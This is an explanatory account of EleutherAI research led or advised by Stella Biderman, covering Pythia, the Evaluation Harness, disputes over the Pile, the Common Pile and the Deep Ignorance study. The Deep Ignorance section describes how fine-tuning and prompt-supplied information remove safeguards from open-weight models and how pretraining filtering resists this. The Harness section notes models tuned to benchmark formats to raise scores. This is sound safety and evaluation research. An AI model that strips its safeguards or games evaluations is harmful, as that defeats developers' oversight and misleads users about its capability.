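For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one set of eight on the Pile and another on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, for a total of 16 models. They trained each model on about 300 billion tokens, using the same text in the same order for all the models in a set. The team saved 154 checkpoints of every model: one before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and one after every 1,000 steps up to 143,000.

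A difference in training text therefore can't explain why a large Pythia model can do something that a small one can't. The explanation is probably size, though the control isn't perfect. The smaller models had higher learning rates, so each training step changed their weights more. Each size was also trained only once on each version of the data, so a small difference between two models could be due to chance.

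In the preliminary version of the suite, three of the model sizes had processed twice as much text per step as the others, and the two largest models had followed a different learning schedule. The team retrained the whole suite to remove these inconsistencies, repeated its experiments and replaced the public models in March 2023.

One experiment tested whether changing the pronouns in the training text would make a model less likely to associate jobs with a particular gender. The researchers took four models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7 percent of each model's training on the same text, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21 percent. Since everything else stayed the same, they could attribute any change in behavior to the pronouns.

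They measured the effect with two tests. In WinoBias, a model reads a sentence about two workers, such as a mover and a librarian, and chooses "him" or "her" to replace one of them. A score of 1 means it always picks the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means it shows no bias. Scores fell at every model size, and the 6.9-billion model went from favoring the stereotypical pronoun to favoring the other one. Bias also fell, most clearly in the larger models, on CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version. Performance barely fell on LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word.

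This is good evidence that a fairly small amount of text late in training can change a model's biases, but weaker evidence that the models became fair. A model that had come to predict "her" everywhere could also score close to 0.5 on WinoBias, and the largest model overshot 0.5. Biderman and colleagues left open whether the uneven CrowS-Pairs results reflected real changes in the models or an unreliable test.

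Biderman designed the paper's two other experiments. One tested whether models memorize more of the text that comes late in training, as several of the researchers had guessed. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training document and checked whether it could reproduce the next 32 exactly. Memorized passages were spread evenly through training, so a developer can't protect private text by moving it to the beginning or the end.

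The other experiment compared how well models handled common and rare facts. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 12-billion-parameter model was much better at multiplying numbers that appeared often in its training text than rare ones. The gap in accuracy grew from 13 percentage points early in training to 76 at the end. In the 160-million-parameter model, the gap never exceeded about 11 points, largely because that model could hardly multiply.

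Biderman conceived and led the project and led the writing. Hailey Schoelkopf, whom she had met through BigScience, trained the models and planned the pronoun experiment. Quentin Anthony and Shivanshu Purohit made the training code faster, USVSN Sai Prashanth ran the memorization study, and Lintang Sutawika ran the one on common and rare facts. Edward Raff, her colleague at Booz Allen, advised. Stability AI supplied the computing.

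Biderman's work with Nora Belrose also began before the institute existed. In early 2022, Biderman, Igor Ostrovsky and a researcher who writes as Nostalgebraist developed the Tuned Lens, a way to see what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. A model processes text in a series of layers. An earlier method, Nostalgebraist's Logit Lens, applied the model's final step directly to the output of a middle layer. The Tuned Lens first applies a small correction, trained separately for each layer. According to EleutherAI, the project stalled when Ostrovsky started a company and the others were busy. Belrose took it over and finished it, then studied whether similar methods could detect deceptive behavior.

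### The Evaluation Harness

The team tested Pythia with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, EleutherAI's software for running standard tests on language models. The software dates from 2021 or earlier, and Leo Gao is its first-named author. Biderman, Schoelkopf and Sutawika were lead authors on a later paper about what the software's developers had learned.

While evaluating GPT-NeoX-20B, the volunteers had seen that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, depend heavily on how a tester checks the answers. The tester can check the letter of an answer, such as "C", or its full text, such as "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk". EleutherAI compared the resulting gap in scores to the gap between models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

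Scoring a phrase involves further choices. The software adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token in the answer:

log P(answer | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

Every term is zero or negative, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Testers can correct for length in several ways, which give different scores.

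In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five models in two formats on the harder part of ARC, a set of mostly four-choice science questions. In one format, they scored the text of each answer without showing the model the choices. In the other, they listed the choices and scored the letters.

| Model | Answer text | Answer letter |
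|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Each score has an uncertainty of two to three points. Mistral-7B beats Llama-2-7B by less than seven points in one format and by almost 30 in the other. GPT-NeoX-20B does little better than guessing when it has to pick a letter. The contrast is greater on ARC's easier questions, at 72.4 percent against 26.5. Biderman and colleagues noted that if letter scoring had been standard when they built the Pile, they might have concluded that the dataset was garbage.

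They traced many of these difficulties to what they called the Key Problem. People can express a correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being tested. Multiple choice avoids the problem but doesn't resemble how most people use a model. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too.

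The Harness can't solve this, but it lets researchers run the same test in the same way. Users can change each test's default procedure and share their settings in a single file. The software also reports a margin of error by default, because developers often boast of small gains that might disappear in a second run. The margin is especially useful for small tests such as HumanEval, a popular programming test with only 164 problems.

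The choice of defaults is debatable. When people who train models agree on a procedure for a test, the Harness adopts it, even if the test's creators officially specified a different one. Biderman and colleagues gave practical reasons: developers rarely change their habits, and outsiders often can't retest private models and need scores they can compare with the published ones. But in the same paper they complained that developers "grade their own homework", and this rule gives developers influence over how everyone else tests models. Because the Harness is popular, some people have also tuned their models to the exact format that particular versions used, which improved their scores without improving the models.

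Hundreds of papers have used the software, and dozens of organizations, including Nvidia and Cohere, use it internally, according to *lm-eval 0.4.12*, EleutherAI's guide to one of its releases. Hugging Face used it to run its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. By September 2025, almost 10,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked the project, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software.

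### Complaints about the Pile

EleutherAI faced legal trouble over the Pile starting in 2023. Most of it concerned Books3 and the YouTube subtitles, two of the sources that had failed Biderman's consent check.

Books3 held the text of nearly 200,000 books. In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish group representing publishers and other copyright holders, got the site hosting it to take it down. That October Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, and several other authors sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg over the use of pirated books. They later dropped EleutherAI from the case. In July 2024 the news outlet Proof News reported that the subtitles came from more than 170,000 videos and that Apple, Nvidia and Anthropic were among the companies that had trained on them. Some of the videos' creators said nobody had asked their permission. EleutherAI didn't respond to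 the outlet's questions.

EleutherAI addressed the wider dispute in June 2025, when it released a replacement dataset. It argued in the announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*, that dozens of lawsuits had not meaningfully changed where companies got their training text but had made them much more secretive about it. Biderman had told the Senate much the same. This is a good argument for clearer law, but it doesn't address the objection of an author who opposes the copying itself, whether or not a company discloses it.

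### The Common Pile

The new dataset was a better response to those authors. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it is possible to train a good language model without unlicensed text. The paper acknowledges that copyright holders had forced takedowns of the Pile.

They accepted only text in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. That includes Wikipedia and much open-source code, but not works whose licenses forbid commercial use or altered versions, even if the works are free to read.

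People often repost other people's work under a license they have no right to grant, so the team didn't rely on labels alone and rejected several existing collections, including one of YouTube transcripts. They hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that published original speech under an open license, then transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. For web pages, they searched for license notices and manually checked the 1,000 sites that supplied the most text. Their books came largely from library scans of works published before 1929. They left out text written by language models because nobody had settled whether a model trained on unlicensed work could produce openly licensed text.

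The resulting dataset held about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, roughly nine times the size of the Pile. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledged that it probably included some mislabeled text. They also noted that an author who chose an open license years ago may not have foreseen AI training. Many of these licenses require crediting the author, which is easy when sharing the dataset but very hard when a model draws on thousands of documents to write a sentence.

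To test the data, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. The first was trained on a trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and programming but weaker on everyday common sense, probably because the dataset has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. The second was trained on two trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2.

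Openly licensed text can therefore produce a model about as good as the leading small open-weight models of 2023. It was less clear whether there was enough of it to train a much better one. Training the second Comma model required repeating some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests.

Colin Raffel, who sits on the institute's board, led the work with Nikhil Kandpal and Brian Lester of the University of Toronto. Biderman is fifth of the 27 authors, and EleutherAI lists its blog post on the dataset under her name. The team published the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later in 2025.

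The Mozilla Foundation helped fund the project. It had organized a meeting with EleutherAI on open datasets, where the team shared an early draft. That collaboration led to a separate paper in January 2025 on best practices for such datasets, with Stefan Baack as first author and Biderman as second.

### Deep Ignorance

Biderman also proposed a study of how to make an open-weight model's safeguards harder to remove by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the training, and Stephen Casper of the UK government's AI Security Institute led the attempts to break the safeguards. Biderman advised them, as did Geoffrey Irving of the same institute and Yarin Gal of Oxford.

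Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, for example by teaching a model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge needed to answer them generally remains in the weights, and earlier researchers had recovered it with at most a few hundred training steps. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead filtered the pretraining text to remove biology that might help someone make a biological weapon.

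The filter had two stages. A simple program passed any document with fewer than two specialist terms and flagged the rest. More than 90 percent of the collection passed. A small AI classifier could then review the flagged documents and keep those about harmless biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this review and discarded every flagged document. In the version that EleutherAI considered most effective, they used the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

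They trained several models from scratch with the same design as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. To avoid handling dangerous information, they tested the models on a public set of questions about related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version of the test without the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was about as good as an unfiltered model's.

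The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. A leading alternative, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects. It failed after a small amount of the same training, and even after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

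O'Brien and colleagues made clear that the protection is limited. A filtered model can still use dangerous information given in its prompt or found with a search tool. Circuit breaking helps with this, but no combination of defenses they tried withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied it with the information. Filtering also doesn't seem to work for behavior such as abusive language, which doesn't depend on a small set of precise facts.

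Ten thousand steps is also not many for a determined attacker, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The researchers thought good training material would be harder to get than computing power, because the harmless test set and its papers had cost more than $200,000 to produce. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account for EleutherAI's blog, therefore claimed only that filtering resists tampering. EleutherAI hoped this would be enough against people with little data. Filtering would do much less to stop a government or a well-funded group with its own experts.

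The other large uncertainty is scale. All the models were the same size, and the team stopped training them when they were still much less capable than the best models of that size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter left in.
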